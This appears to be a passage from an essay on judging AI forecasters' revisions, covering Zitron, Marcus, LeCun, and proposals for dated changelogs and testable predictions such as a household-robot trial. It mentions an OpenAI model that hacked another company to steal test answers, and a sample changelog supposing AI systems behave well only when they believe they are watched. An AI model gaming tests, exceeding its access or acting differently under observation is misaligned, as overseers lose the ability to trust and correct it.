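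Luu wrote that audit in 2026 about Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI sceptic. He was right to disclose his own investments and past opinions, and to judge Zitron's reasoning separately from the results, because someone can be right by luck or wrong for good reasons. In a November 2024 talk, for instance, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu allows that Meta could still be dying slowly, but he found that Zitron had based the claim on an unusually low outside estimate of Facebook's users. Luu picked that talk arbitrarily rather than at random, so the audit is better evidence about the predictions it covers than about Zitron's overall accuracy.

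### A sceptic whose examples stopped working

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted that language models can become generally intelligent. In 2019 he was pointing out simple mistakes by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to test the idea that a system could learn to use language correctly just from a large amount of text. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *My Bet* (2022), Marcus thought GPT-2 had been a noble test of this idea and that its failure proved something more was necessary.

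Alexander gave the same prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3. One began with two trophies on a table and tested simple arithmetic. He also tried a similar prompt each time to check whether OpenAI had fixed Marcus's examples by hand, and found that it hadn't.

Marcus restated his position in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, more than three years after the original criticism. He wrote that "lots of individual mistakes have been addressed" but that he hadn't changed. He still blamed the remaining mistakes on a lack of world models (internal representations of how things unfold over time), which he called the central flaw in large language models. He gave new examples of easy word problems that the latest system got wrong, even after an update aimed at mathematics.

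Marcus made both claims, and the evidence came between them, so the second could be a revision of the first. His broad thesis, that language models need something more, is a restatement. He says he already meant world models in 2019. This later statement is weaker evidence than the 2019 texts would be, but Alexander's summary at least confirms that Marcus wanted an extra ingredient. Marcus also admitted that the old mistakes had mostly gone, so he didn't silently revise his position on that point.

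But Marcus's old evidence has lost most of its force. If GPT-2's mistakes proved that training on text wasn't enough, a larger model trained in much the same way should have made them too. Marcus can offer new mistakes, but he then has to explain why these will last when the others didn't. This doesn't refute his thesis, but it gives readers a reason to be more careful the next time he infers a lasting limit from a current error.

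Whether the restatement is ad hoc depends on what would count against it. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander reads Marcus as someone who would compare a model to a giant lookup table even if it answered every reasoning problem. If so, no answer by a model could count against Marcus, just as no harmless model could count against someone who keeps raising the level at which AI becomes dangerous. But this is an opponent's paraphrase, and Marcus could settle this by naming a kind of mistake that he expects language models to still be making on a specific date. Alexander himself thought that human world models are messy too, which would make the difference between people and language models one of degree.

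Marcus isn't mainly a sceptic about AI risk, but he accused one, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, of the same kind of silent revision that critics see in MIRI. According to Marcus, LeCun first dismissed Marcus's criticism of language models as a rearguard battle, then began making the same points "as if he never disagreed". Marcus names a person, but he is LeCun's rival, and his charge would need dated statements from LeCun to support it.

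In March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun listed four abilities that intelligence requires: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. He said that language models had none of them or had them only "in a very primitive way", and a moment later that they "certainly can't plan". In April 2026, he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI and fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*.

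The broad claim is again a restatement. The claim about planning looks less plausible now, because the OpenAI model that hacked another company that July to steal test answers was carrying out what most people would call a plan. LeCun could reply that the plan was primitive, but he would then have to say what an advanced plan looks like.

It is less clear that this matters to LeCun's view of AI risk. Fridman introduced him as someone who believes AGI will arrive one day, be good, and stay under human control. If that is right, his optimism can't depend on machines being unable to plan. Evidence that they can plan suggests dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than he expected, but it doesn't address whatever reasons he has for thinking people will control them.

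### Making the next dispute easier to settle

Authors could prevent many of these disputes by keeping better records, most simply by leaving the old text alone and adding a dated note. Garfinkel put a link to his later reflections at the top of his post and a note beside the coherence arguments, so readers can see what he wrote, what he would change, and why. Barnett's note at the top of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* works the same way, but he did not mark his changes further down.

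An author with many texts can keep a changelog, a single dated list of changes of mind. Hale's might say:

> **4 March 2026.** In 2012 I wrote that dangerous systems would misbehave openly in tests. They are passing the tests, so I was wrong. I now think they recognise when they are being tested, and my argument needs this premise. I will give it up if they behave just as well when convinced that nobody is watching.

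Those few sentences would rule out a charge of silent revision. They also identify the premise, so critics know what to attack, and give in advance an observation that would refute it. Without the last sentence, the entry would be honest, but the new claim might still be ad hoc.

It also helps if authors say how much a piece of work matters to their wider case. In a 2023 discussion with Barnett, Shah warned against reading too much into papers written for machine learning conferences, because reviewers might object to the real motive for the work. He had heard of one reviewer who rejected a technically solid paper for being about AGI safety. Shah also admitted he had finished some projects partly because he had a thesis to write. Someone who reads those papers years later could easily mistake their topic for the problem that worried him most.

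Stating observations in advance is harder, and Barnett's contribution to that discussion shows why. He started from a 2019 post in which Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov warned that a household robot optimizes only for what its reward function includes, so it may break a vase that nobody told it to protect. Barnett asked readers to imagine that between 2024 and 2029 someone builds a robot that cleans a room as its user intends. It breaks no vases, respects "all basic moral norms you can think of", lets people shut it down whenever they like, and finishes in a reasonable time. He thought this would solve a substantial part of the problem Shah and Krasheninnikov had described. He also predicted that many LessWrong users, perhaps most, would reply that they had never considered it the hard part.

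This is much better than waiting for the robot and then arguing about what everyone had expected. It has a period of years and describes behaviour that people could watch. But several things remain vague:

- Barnett doesn't say how many rooms the robot has to clean, or how often it may fail. One good demonstration would prove little.
- Nobody can test "all basic moral norms", and most of them don't come up while cleaning a room.
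- Letting people switch it off means little if the robot never has a reason or an opportunity to resist.
- The 2019 post set aside failures caused by unfamiliar surroundings. If the robot breaks a vase in a strange house, one side will blame its goals and the other will blame the house.
- "Many LessWrong users" can't retract anything, because they never made a claim together.

A version that people could settle might put the robot in 100 homes it has never seen, for a month. Owners would interrupt it at random, including when stopping would spoil the job. To pass, it could break no more than a professional cleaner does. Shah, Yudkowsky, Barnett and anyone else interested would each write down beforehand how far a success or a failure would change their estimate of the risk from superintelligence. Yudkowsky might write "not at all". Barnett could then argue that this is unreasonable, but he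 couldn't accuse Yudkowsky of changing his standard after seeing the result. They should also agree on what to conclude if nobody has built the robot by the end of 2029, since robots' hands might still be too clumsy.
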